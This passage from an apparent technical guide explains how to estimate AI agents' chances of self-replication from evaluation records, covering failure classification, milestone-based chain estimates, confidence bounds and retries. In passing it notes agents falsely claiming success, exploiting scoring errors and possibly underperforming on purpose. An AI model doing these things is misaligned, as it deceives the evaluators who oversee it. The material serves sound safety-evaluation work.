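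| Claimed completion without action | A report of success, but no actions that could have produced it | Repeat, and ask for proof of the result |
| Selective omission | Real work on most of the task, but none on one required part | Test that part separately |
| Early stopping | The agent ends the attempt with time and budget to spare | Repeat, with prompts to carry on |
| Lack of ability | Sustained effort in a working environment that still fails | Count it as a failure |

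A failure supports an inability argument only when lack of ability caused it. With the other five causes, the test did not measure what it was meant to, so the agent's ability on those attempts remains unknown.

Evaluators should check for faults in the environment first, because these can distort every later judgment. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, suggest searching for standard error messages, such as those for missing commands, timeouts and denied permissions. A more direct check is to run a known correct solution through the task. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of why agents fail, did this for nine environments in which every agent it tested had failed. All nine accepted the correct solution, so the tasks were hard but not faulty.

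Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found worse problems in a benchmark where agents act as airline customer-service staff. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively more often, which is a good sign that a task is faulty. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including instructions that contradicted the expected answer and errors in the database. With those tasks removed, the average share of tasks that agents solved five times out of five rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Part of the rise could be because the remaining tasks were easier, but an evaluator who trusted the first figure would have badly underrated the agents.

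Every model failed RepliBench's identity check, which is the first of these warning signs. But when the institute looked at the output, it found that models often produced identity cards that were far too simple. This suggests a real lack of ability with the tools they had at the time.

Even blatant refusals can go unnoticed in a table of scores. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the AI Security Institute examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cybersecurity challenges. One model refused outright in about 30 per cent of its attempts, often by repeatedly typing its refusal into the tool meant for answers. The institute concluded that it could not say whether this model was able to solve those tasks. Three other models started work and then gave up, saying that the task was impossible or asking the user for help, which the institute calls soft refusals.

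Searching for phrases such as "sorry" finds only some refusals. Dubois and colleagues tried it on a set of cybersecurity tasks and missed refusals that were worded differently, so they had a language model classify whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Its labels matched a researcher's on 99 per cent of 400 samples. During this check, they also found attempts in which a model abandoned a task and blamed an unsolvable challenge or a faulty environment, and they classed these as indirect refusals. This is debatable because an agent that calls a task unsolvable may be unable to solve it. The only way to tell refusal from inability is to repeat the attempt with firmer instructions.

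Before categorising a false claim of success, reviewers need to compare it with the agent's actions and the final state of the machines. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, 75 per cent of GPT-5.5's failed runs ended with the model wrongly declaring the task complete. In many of these runs, the agent did real work but made a mistake, such as changing the wrong device or missing a requirement. These can be genuine failures of ability. A claim with no work behind it, which the institute saw in RepliBench, is uninformative.

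Early stopping is the hardest category of failure to defend as evidence of inability, because a short prompt might be enough to prevent it. The institute found that some RepliBench runs failed because models submitted incomplete solutions or ended the run early, despite instructions not to. Persistence is arguably an ability, and an agent that always gives up would not replicate in its current form. But software around the model can detect a pause and tell it to continue. The institute's cybersecurity agents already had such a prompt, and the institute suspected that better wording might have made several of them use their tools more reliably.

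Many failed attempts contain several faults, and without a rule for choosing which one to count as the cause, two reviewers could report quite different numbers from the same transcripts. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) sorted 263 failures by the earliest mistake that the evidence supported and that explained the outcome, and recorded other problems as secondary. Under this rule, if an agent loses its connection, tries three bad workarounds and then claims success, the failure is counted as "broken environment".

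The share of failures that reviewers have to discard varies widely between benchmarks, so an evaluator can't reuse another benchmark's correction factor. In *ProbeAgent*'s audit of 940 failures, 95.0 per cent were substantive and only 3.1 per cent came from faults in the test software, whereas half the airline tasks were faulty. Reading a random sample of the failures helps, but the formula for zero successes applies here too. A reviewer who reads 30 failures and finds none spurious can conclude only that fewer than about 10 per cent of all the failures are spurious. If a step blocks every route to replication, all of its failures are worth reading.

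Successes need checking too. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents found the answers online or exploited errors in the scoring, so a reviewer who corrects only the failures will push every estimate upwards. Some failures that look genuine may also be deliberate underperformance, which may not be visible in a transcript. It should be treated as part of the problem of weak elicitation.

### Twenty failures, eight of them reclassified

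In an invented example, an agent fails all 20 attempts at a single task, which is to keep a copy of itself running after its machine restarts. Its observed success rate is zero, and the upper limit is 13.9 per cent.

A reviewer then reads the transcripts. In 12 of them, the environment worked properly and the agent worked steadily but could not do the task. Of the other eight, the agent refused in three, stopped early in two, claimed success without acting in one, and skipped a required part in one. In the last, the test network failed.

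Without those eight attempts, the agent has failed all 12 remaining attempts. The observed success rate is still zero, but its upper limit rises to 22.1 per cent. If the agent had also succeeded in five further attempts, excluding the eight would have raised the estimated success rate from 5 in 25 (20 per cent) to 5 in 17 (29 per cent).

Dropping the eight attempts assumes they would have gone much like the other 12, and there are reasons to doubt this. An agent may give up mostly when it is stuck, so the dropped attempts would probably have failed anyway, or it may refuse mostly when it can see how to do the task, so they were its best chances. If all eight would have succeeded, the success rate would have been 8 in 20, or 40 per cent. The transcripts alone therefore leave the estimate anywhere between zero and 40 per cent, even before allowing for chance.

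The evaluator repairs the network, changes the instructions and repeats the eight attempts, and two of them succeed. The estimate is now 2 in 20, or 10 per cent, with an upper limit of 28 per cent, and the estimated pass@10 rises from zero to 76 per cent. If the new instructions could also have helped in the other 12 attempts, the evaluator should repeat those, because their results come from an agent with worse instructions. The two successes already show that the agent can do this step at least some of the time, so the step no longer supports an inability argument on its own. Its contribution to the safety margin depends on how its success rate combines with those of the other steps in the chain.

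## Combining step success rates into a chain estimate

The agent in the last example kept a copy running after a restart in 2 of 20 attempts. Suppose its route to replication has three other steps, and it completes them in 19, 18 and 16 of 20 attempts. If the steps do not affect one another, its estimated chance of completing the whole chain is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.10 ≈ 0.068,

or about 7 per cent. Against a threshold of one success in ten, this agent falls just short. Before anyone relies on that figure, they need to know when multiplying is allowed and how far off the answer could be.

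### The product rule

Imagine 100 attempts at a chain of two steps. Sixty get through the first step, and 30 of those 60 also get through the second. The chain's success rate is 30 in 100, which equals 60 per cent times 50 per cent. The second figure is a conditional probability, because it counts only the attempts that reached the second step. For a chain of n steps S₁ to Sₙ, the same reasoning gives

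P(chain) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁),

where the vertical bar means "given that". This rule is exact and assumes nothing about how the steps are related. It does require each rate to come from attempts that arrived at the step in the normal way. The failures at the handover between Palisade's two agents, for example, belong in the second agent's rate, but a test that started it from a tidy prepared state would have missed them.

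If an agent's chance at each step is the same however the earlier steps went, the conditions drop out and the rule becomes

P(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If each of four steps succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 80 per cent roughly triples the chain rate, to 41 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent brings the chain rate to 81 per cent. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, point out that small reductions in an agent's error rate can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability.

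The chain can never succeed more often than its weakest step. In the opening example, making the other three steps perfect would raise the chain's success rate only from 7 to 10 per cent, while doubling the rate at the weak step would raise it to 14 per cent. Averaging the step rates obscures the weak step's effect. The four rates average 69 per cent, and four steps that each succeeded 69 per cent of the time would complete the chain in about 22 per cent of attempts, three times the real figure.

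The weakest step also contributes most of the uncertainty. If step i has rate pᵢ and the tester made nᵢ attempts at it, the standard error of the chain estimate, as a fraction of the estimate itself, is roughly the square root of

(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)/(nₙpₙ).

In the example, the restart step contributes 0.45 to this sum and the other three together contribute 0.02. The 95 per cent range for the chain is about 2 to 26 per cent, so the agent could be on either side of the threshold. This range is rough because two successes are too few for the formula to be accurate. With 60 more attempts at the restart step and the same success rate, the range would narrow to between 3 and 14 per cent. Spreading those 60 attempts over the three strong steps instead would leave the original range almost unchanged.

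### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the product rule into a test procedure in 2024. The evaluator first divides a task into milestones, which are subtasks that the agent must complete in a fixed order. For each milestone, the evaluator starts the agent as though it had already completed the earlier ones, runs it several times and records how often it succeeds. Multiplying these rates gives the estimate for the whole task:

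P̂(task) = p̂₁ × p̂₂ × … × p̂ₙ,

where p̂ᵢ is the share of runs that passed milestone i. The starting state can come from a "golden" solution, which a person writes, or from an earlier run in which the agent itself got that far.

The method is attractive because complete successes are rare. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each one 10 per cent of the time, so it completes the task once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who made 100 attempts at the whole task would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no successes. With 100 attempts at each milestone instead, which might cost about the same because each covers only part of the task, the standard error would be about 64 per cent of the estimate. That is imprecise, but enough to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100. Højmark and colleagues prove that, with the same number of runs at each milestone as for the whole task, the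 variance of the milestone estimate is never higher than that of the direct estimate. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance, but the result also holds with the exact one.

Google has reported results from these tasks in a coarser form. Its technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) compares three models on ten self-proliferation challenges, such as setting up an open model on a cloud server. (Self-proliferation is Google's term for replication together with acquiring resources.) No model completed any challenge unaided:

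| Model | Challenges completed | Challenges with success on every milestone | Milestones passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 |

The last column shows progress that the zeros don't reflect, but a chain estimate also requires the success rate at each milestone. The middle column is harder to interpret. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every milestone of two challenges from prepared starts but completed neither challenge when working alone. Its milestone success rates may multiply to a small probability, or the prepared starts may have removed a difficulty it otherwise faced, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

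### Expert best-of-N

If an agent fails a milestone every time, its plain estimate for the task is zero, which says nothing about how close it came. For these cases, Phuong and colleagues proposed measuring how much help the agent needs. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator samples N possible next messages from the model and sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. If that message is number i on the list, the evaluator records a cost of

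log₂(i(i + 1)) bits,

where a bit is the amount of information in one yes-or-no answer. The agent then continues from the chosen message, and the procedure repeats until the task is done or the agent runs out of messages.

To turn the help into a probability, the method assigns each choice a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)) and multiplies the weights:

P̂(task) = 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1)).

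If the expert picks the first message, then the second, then the fifth, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/30, or 1 in 360, which is about 8.5 bits. The weights aren't based on how often the model would have chosen a useful message itself, although they resemble probabilities in that they add up to 1 over an endless list and fall as the expert goes further down.

The method underestimates success even on the easiest steps. If the model's first suggestion would always work, the weight is still only 1/2, so an agent that needs no help over ten messages gets an estimate of 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues explain this error using importance sampling, a technique that samples from a distribution in which the rare event is more common and then corrects for the change. The proper correction is the event's true probability divided by its probability under the altered sampling. For a step at which almost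 any message works, that ratio should be near 1, but the method caps it at 1/2.

They also argue that no other conversion from bits to probability could fix the method. Each trivial step added to the end of an easy task with a low bit count, such as printing "hello world", adds at least one bit but hardly changes the chance of success. With enough of these steps, the easy task has the same bit count as a hard one, so the same bit count would have to convert to two very different success rates.

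Google's published counts illustrate the problem. *Gemma 2* reports that an expert would have to supply 12,462 bits for Gemma 2 27B to complete all ten challenges, an average of 1,246 bits each. The formula converts that average into a success probability of about 1 in 10³⁷⁵, which is not credible. The bits may still be useful as a rough record of how much help a model needs on a fixed set of tasks, which is closer to a margin in effort. Gemini 1.5 Pro needed 11,046 bits and Gemini 1.0 Ultra needed 13,026, which ranks the models in the same order as their milestone counts.

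### Estimates against true success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested the accuracy of the two methods on tasks that agents could complete often enough for a direct count. The ten tasks had between two and eight milestones each, and several were adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. In one task, the agent follows puzzles through a series of folders, and in another it debugs a program and uses the output in a mathematical problem. The team chose tasks in which each part depends on the one before, which should favour the milestone method. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks, and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo attempted the other four.

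The team made 100 runs of each complete task and 100 runs at each milestone. To start a later milestone, they picked a random run that had passed the previous milestone, so the agent continued from its own work. They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under the strict standard, a run counted only if the agent submitted the right answer to every milestone in the right order. Under the realistic standard, only the final answer had to be right.

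| Task | Milestone estimate (97.5% upper limit) | True rate, every milestone in order | True rate, final answer only | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% (23.2%) | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% (32.8%) | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% (39.8%) | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
| Debugging program | 36.4% (45.2%) | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
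| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% (75.3%) | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Food sales | 76.9% (84.4%) | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Double then double | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

The milestone method did well under the strict standard. Its estimates averaged 44 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the true rates, and only one true rate lay outside its 97.5 per cent interval. When only the final answer mattered, the true rates averaged 58 per cent, and seven of the ten were above the method's upper limit. Multiplying the step rates was therefore sound for the strict standard, but it tended to underestimate how often the agent gets the job done, which is what people care about.

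A milestone estimate misses successes because it counts only one sequence of steps, while an agent can succeed through any sequence that completes the task. The agent may do the steps in another order or skip one. Some of the underestimate may also come from agents that did a step correctly but never submitted the answer. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to be worse in complex real tasks, which can be completed in more ways.

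For nine tasks, the estimate was within about a factor of two of the true rate, an error that many safety decisions could tolerate. For the hardest task, the estimate was 0.1 per cent, but the agent succeeded in 3 of 100 runs. Three successes are few, but they would still be very surprising if the true rate were 0.3 per cent, the method's upper limit. That task resembles a replication test more than the others do, because success is rare. One task isn't enough to show that the bias generally grows as success becomes rarer, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that the error will stay within a factor of two.

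A partial remedy is to estimate each known route separately. The chance of succeeding by at least one route cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of replicating by renting a server and a 4 per cent chance by taking one over, its chance of replicating by either route is at most 5 per cent. This limit does not cover routes that the evaluator has not thought of.

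Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates averaged 3 per cent and showed little relation to the true rates. In "double then double", the agent submits the number 1, then repeatedly doubles it and submits the result. The agent succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but the method estimated 0.4 per cent, which is what its formula gives when an expert accepts the first suggestion eight times in a row. The team made only three expert-guided runs per task and left failed runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the method is unreliable for safety decisions. It can still uncover rare behaviour, and it works for tasks that nobody can divide into milestones, but an expert has to read several candidate messages at every step.

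They recommend borrowing instead from the study of rare events, where engineers have long estimated small probabilities as products of larger ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses one such technique, adaptive multilevel splitting. The researcher draws many samples, scores each by how close it comes to the rare event, discards the lowest scorers, and copies and varies the rest. After several rounds, the remaining samples reach the event. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so if the researcher keeps a tenth of the samples in each of six rounds, the estimate is 1 in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a related technique, subset simulation, to estimate how often a model's responses exceed a given severity.

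Both techniques use the samples to set each level, so nobody has to specify a sequence of milestones. Applying them to replication would require a score that rises steadily as an agent gets closer to a working copy, and a way to vary a long run partway through. Rerunning an agent for several hours takes far more compute than generating another response to a prompt, so milestones will probably remain the practical choice for a while.

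### One bound for forty failures

Many of the records that matter most contain no successes. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call such a record a clean sheet and reanalyse one that Phuong and colleagues published. Two early Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, attempted a self-proliferation task called "Implement paper", which had four milestones. Each model made ten unaided runs from a prepared state at each milestone, and all forty failed. In its technical report on these models, *Gemini* (2023), Google described its self-proliferation results only in words, writing that it did not find the agents close to success on most such tasks. For "Implement paper", Phuong and colleagues gave an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete attempt succeeds.

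The Bayesian calculation starts by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely at each milestone, then updates that assumption with the test results. After ten failures at each milestone, low rates are much more likely than high ones, and the expected rate at each is 1 in 12. The calculation then finds the value that the product of all four rates has a 97.5 per cent probability of staying below.

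A reader checking this figure by hand would probably calculate an upper limit for each milestone and multiply the limits together. After ten failures, the 97.5 per cent limit is 28.5 per cent with the Bayesian assumption, or 30.8 per cent using the usual formula for an unbroken run of failures without that assumption. Multiplying four such limits gives about 1 in 150 with the assumption and 1 in 110 without it, both at least eighteen times the published bound.

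Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but multiplying the separate limits assumes the evaluator was as unlucky as each limit allows at all four milestones at once. If every true success rate were 30.8 per cent, the chance of ten failures in ten attempts would be 1 in 40 at each milestone and 1 in 2.56 million at all four. A bound meant to be wrong no more than 2.5 per cent of the time need not allow for anything so unlikely.

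Engineers face the reverse problem when they test a machine's parts and want a lower limit on the reliability of the whole. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a machine that works only if both of its parts work. One part passed all six of its tests and the other passed all eight. Multiplying separate limits for the parts shows, with 90 per cent confidence, that the machine works at least 41.7 per cent of the time. Calculating a single limit for the whole machine from the same tests raises that figure to 68.1 per cent at the same confidence level.

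Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also calculate a single limit for the whole chain, without any prior assumption about the rates. They ask which combinations of four rates would produce forty failures at least 2.5 per cent of the time, and then look for the combination most favourable to the agent. For a single complete attempt, the worst case comes when all four rates are equal, at

p̄ = 1 − 40^(−1/40) ≈ 0.088.

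An agent with these rates would complete the chain once in about 16,600 attempts. The same forty failures thus support very different bounds:

| Calculation | Upper bound for one complete attempt |
|---|---|
| Separate limits, strict enough to guarantee 97.5% confidence in all four together | 1 in 40 |
| Separate 97.5% limits, multiplied | 1 in 110 |
| Separate Bayesian 97.5% limits, multiplied | 1 in 150 |
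| One Bayesian bound for the whole chain (Phuong and colleagues) | 1 in 2,700 |
| One confidence limit for the whole chain, from the rates of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues | 1 in 16,600 |

The last two figures measure different things, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues decline to compare their results with the Bayesian bound. A Bayesian bound describes what to believe about these models, given the starting assumption, while a confidence limit describes how often the procedure would mislead people who used it repeatedly. The guarantee behind the 1 in 16,600 holds only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance and certifies nothing if even one run succeeds. Someone who sees a success and then switches to a different formula loses the guarantee.

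That rule would be useless for the agent at the start of this section, which has successes at every step. Li's more general method can handle such records. It ranks every result the tests could have produced, then searches for the most extreme system reliability still compatible with the observed result. The search has to be exhaustive. In Li's example, stopping early could give a reliability of 72.25 per cent for a machine whose true figure is 72 per cent. An incomplete search for an agent's highest possible success rate would also err on the reassuring side, by giving a rate that is too low.

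### What the certificate covers

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues mainly wanted to bound the risk over a campaign of many attempts, and they set the acceptable risk at 1 per cent. The number of attempts they can certify depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the forty failures certify up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. In B attempts, an unbroken run of four successes could end at B − 3 places, so the risk is at most (B − 3) × p̄⁴. A computer search over all the compatible rates raises the certified number to 185, the most this method can give. If the agent instead keeps every milestone it passes, the same record certifies only 10 attempts.

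More testing helps a great deal if failures erase all progress, but little if the agent keeps its progress. With 20 runs at each milestone instead of 10, the limit p̄ falls by about half. When failures erase all progress, this reduction compounds over the four steps, and the formula certifies 2,427 attempts. For an agent that keeps its progress, the number rises only from 10 to 19. With five runs at each milestone, the formula certifies 15 attempts in the first case and 6 in the second.

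The certificate holds only if the agent follows the chain as drawn, without skipping milestones or taking another route. The agent's chance of success at each milestone must also never exceed the success rate in the tests, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. An agent that learns from its failures could violate this condition.

The certificate is valid only if the agent would do no better from states produced by its own earlier work than from the prepared ones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that their test does not check it. If a prepared state is too easy, for instance because everything is installed correctly, the bound is conservative. But a prepared state can also be too hard, which breaks the assumption. For example, an agent that wrote its own setup script knows where the files are, but it may not know this when it inherits someone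 else's work. When an agent has no successful runs, evaluators cannot avoid the problem by starting from them, as Højmark and colleagues did.

The Bayesian bound depends on the same prepared states and the same single route, and it covers only one attempt. Both bounds also depend heavily on how many milestones the evaluator defines. With ten failures at each milestone, and each failure erasing all progress, the certified number of attempts is 8 for three milestones, 169 for four and 222,455 for six. The figure for six is justified if the agent really faces six separate obstacles, but an evaluator can also reach it without justification by splitting one obstacle into several milestones.

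Four failed milestones may all reflect one missing ability, such as recovering from an error message. If a single hidden cause decided whether every step of an attempt succeeded, the forty failures would all be evidence about that cause, and the upper limit for the chain would be 8.8 per cent, or about 1 in 11. That is roughly 1,500 times higher than the 1 in 16,600 that follows if the conditions hold, but still just below a threshold of one success in ten. The forty failures would therefore support a claim that a single attempt falls below that threshold, provided that the drawn route is the only one and the prepared states were no harder than real ones. To claim that the agent is thousands of times below the threshold, the evaluator would also have to show that the four milestones test separate obstacles.

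## Allowing for dependent steps, retries and many copies

The chain estimates so far assume one try at each step and mostly a single attempt at the whole chain. In practice, an agent can repeat a failed step, move on to another target, or run thousands of copies that do the same. How much this helps depends on whether the agent failed by chance or because of an obstacle that will still be there next time.

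### Retries and fixed obstacles

Suppose a chain has four steps and the agent succeeds at each in 20 per cent of tries. With one try per step and no connection between them, it completes the chain 0.2⁴ = 0.16 per cent of the time. If it gets k independent tries at each of n steps, its rate at each step rises from pass@1 to pass@k, and the chain's success rate is

P(chain) = [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]ⁿ.

Allowing ten tries at each step raises the success rate per step from 20 to 89 per cent. The success rate for the whole chain rises to 63 per cent, almost 400 times the rate with one try per step. An agent that fails four tries in five at every step may therefore still complete the chain more often than not.

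The formula assumes that a failed try leaves the agent where it was and that the next try has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that each step always works on 20 per cent of targets, such as servers or companies' sign-up processes, and never works on the rest. The average success rate is still 20 per cent, but an agent that fails once on a target will fail there every time.

It also matters whether the same targets block every step. A carefully run company probably has both strict sign-up checks and good monitoring, while a careless one may have neither. The table compares three agents that all succeed at each step in 20 per cent of single tries:

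| Why steps fail | One try per step, one target | Ten tries per step, one target | One try per step on each of ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.16% | 63% | 1.6% |
| Fixed obstacles, unrelated from step to step | 0.16% | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| Fixed obstacles, with the same targets open at every step | 20% | 20% | 89% |

Retrying the same target helps only if failures are due to chance, while switching targets helps most if a few targets are open at every step. In that case, multiplying the four average success rates underestimates the chance of success by a factor of 125, even for a single pass.

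Real steps fall somewhere in between. To allow for this, an evaluator can calculate the chain's success rate separately for each target, including retries, and average only at the end:

P(chain) = the average over targets of [1 − (1 − p₁)^k₁] × … × [1 − (1 − pₙ)^kₙ].

Here pᵢ is the agent's success rate at step i on that particular target, and kᵢ is the number of tries it gets there.

Measuring these rates requires repeated runs. If a tester tries every target once, all three agents in the table produce the same record. With two tries per target, the agent that fails by chance succeeds twice on about 4 per cent of targets, while an agent facing fixed obstacles does so on 20 per cent. In a test with 50 targets, that is two targets compared with ten. A tester can estimate how much the true success rate varies between targets by subtracting the square of the average success rate from the share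 of targets with two successes. A result near zero means that the targets are about equally hard and retries should help.

To find out whether the same targets are open at every step, the tester has to run every step on one set of targets and check whether the successes fall on the same ones. A benchmark that simulates a separate environment for each component task cannot show this.

The obstacle may also lie in the agent. If a model lacks knowledge the task requires, it and its copies will fail on every target, and the transcripts will show the same mistake each time. Retries and new targets won't help, but the safety margin, measured in effort, may still be small because someone could supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

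### Errors repaired and errors carried forward

An agent's work on one step also affects later steps. If an agent can notice and repair earlier mistakes, it completes the chain more often than the product of its success rates on the individual steps suggests. It may also build on a mistake, so that one early error ruins all the later work.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps greatly overestimated how often prompted web agents completed longer tasks in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023). The study joined between two and eight simple tasks, such as ticking boxes and entering a password, into each of 50 longer ones. The prompted agents completed 94.0 per cent of the simple tasks but only 24.9 per cent of the combined ones. If failures were independent, even eight steps at 94 per cent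 each would all succeed 61 per cent of the time. Smaller models trained on the simple tasks fell less sharply, from 85.4 to 54.8 per cent.

The agents often left out necessary steps when the instructions became long. When the instructions mentioned the tasks in reverse order, as in "do B after doing A", the success rate fell from 24.9 to 18.0 per cent for the prompted agents and from 54.8 to 31.0 per cent for the trained ones. Every combined task required the agent to turn a long instruction into an ordered plan. None of the simple tasks tested this, so the product of the simple-task success rates did not account for it. The product was still useful for ranking the 50 combined tasks, as it had a correlation of 0.691 with actual success.

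Most of these agents ran on GPT-3.5, so the percentages are dated, but the study's design helps explain why Højmark and colleagues found a much smaller error. Furuta and colleagues measured each simple task in isolation, as RepliBench does with its component tasks. Højmark and colleagues started each milestone from the agent's own earlier work, so their rates already included some of the difficulty of joining the steps. Multiplying scores from isolated tasks can therefore overstate an agent's chance of completing all the steps in a single pass.

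A more recent study compared whole-task performance with a prediction based on subtasks. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave eight models tasks with simulated blocks. They first measured each relevant skill alone, such as estimating a block's height, then simulated how well a model with those skills could do the full task. Their score is

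(actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result),

so a model that makes full use of its skills scores 1, and one that acts at random scores 0.

Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. Every model took fewer measurements when height estimation was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once. The growing length of the text the models had to work with did not explain the decline.

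The gap varied from step to step. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out a building plan about as well within a larger task as they did when building was the whole task, although the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building when that was its only task, but did no better than the other models on the larger task.

Everitt and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a failure to use abilities that the models have. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" removed some of the shortfall, and further training might remove more. If their interpretation is right, an evaluator should not count the shortfall towards the safety margin, and the higher figure predicted from the subtasks is safer to use in an inability argument, even though it overstates what the agent did in the test. However, the experiment was simple, and the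 models lacked the kind of scaffolding that replication agents use.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also gives direct evidence that errors lead to further errors. Models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes in their working text, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Showing a model only its most recent turns improved its performance significantly, but this works only if later steps don't need the older information. Asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarizes this line of research, reports that the effect occurs regardless of model size but disappears in thinking mode, where a model reasons at length before it answers. Earlier mistakes may therefore cause fewer later ones in agents that use this mode.

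*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models' results with the product rule, using 23,392 runs. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 per cent of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, the rule predicts 0.758⁴, or 33.0 per cent, but the model completed 22.2 per cent. The paper attributes the shortfall to agents' tendency to persist with a wrong idea.

The averages for all ten models do not support a general rule that agents do worse than the product of their step success rates. Average success fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 50.5 per cent on long ones, where the product would be 34 per cent (0.763⁴). Averaging strong and weak models together may account for much of the gap between 50.5 and 34 per cent. Success then rose slightly, to 52.1 per cent, on the longest tasks. Adding steps can never raise the product, so these tasks must have differed in more than length.

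*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found, across nine models and 10,664 runs, that success fell with length on every task that was not trivial for the model. The type of task seemed to matter almost as much as the model. An evaluator therefore can't measure the error in the product of step success rates on one kind of task and apply the same correction to a replication chain.

### A constant failure rate, and later tests of it

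Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how success falls with task length. He used METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, with each task's length measured by how long it takes a person. The results fitted a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

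P(success) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 25 per cent of two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of four-hour tasks.

This is the product rule applied to a long series of small steps, any of which can end the attempt. If the model is right, it suggests that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. It predicts that an agent will succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as T₅₀. METR had measured an 80 per cent length of 15 minutes and a T₅₀ of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. People did better on long tasks than the rule predicts. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but their actual rate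 was still above 20 per cent.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had added a second parameter, κ, to the curve:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^κ).

If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. It was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For a T₅₀ of one hour, the three values give these success rates:

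| Task length | Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | Typical agent (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The bottom row matters most for a safety margin, because replication is probably long compared with the tasks most agents can do reliably. For a task eight times as long as T₅₀, the success probability under the constant rate is less than a twentieth of that under the newer curve. An evaluator who relied on the constant rate could badly overstate the margin.

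The newer curve may not be right either. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better, and that the two curves give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent can complete 99 per cent of the time. He concludes that estimates at such extreme success rates are deeply uncertain. The same presumably applies to estimates of rare successes on very long tasks.

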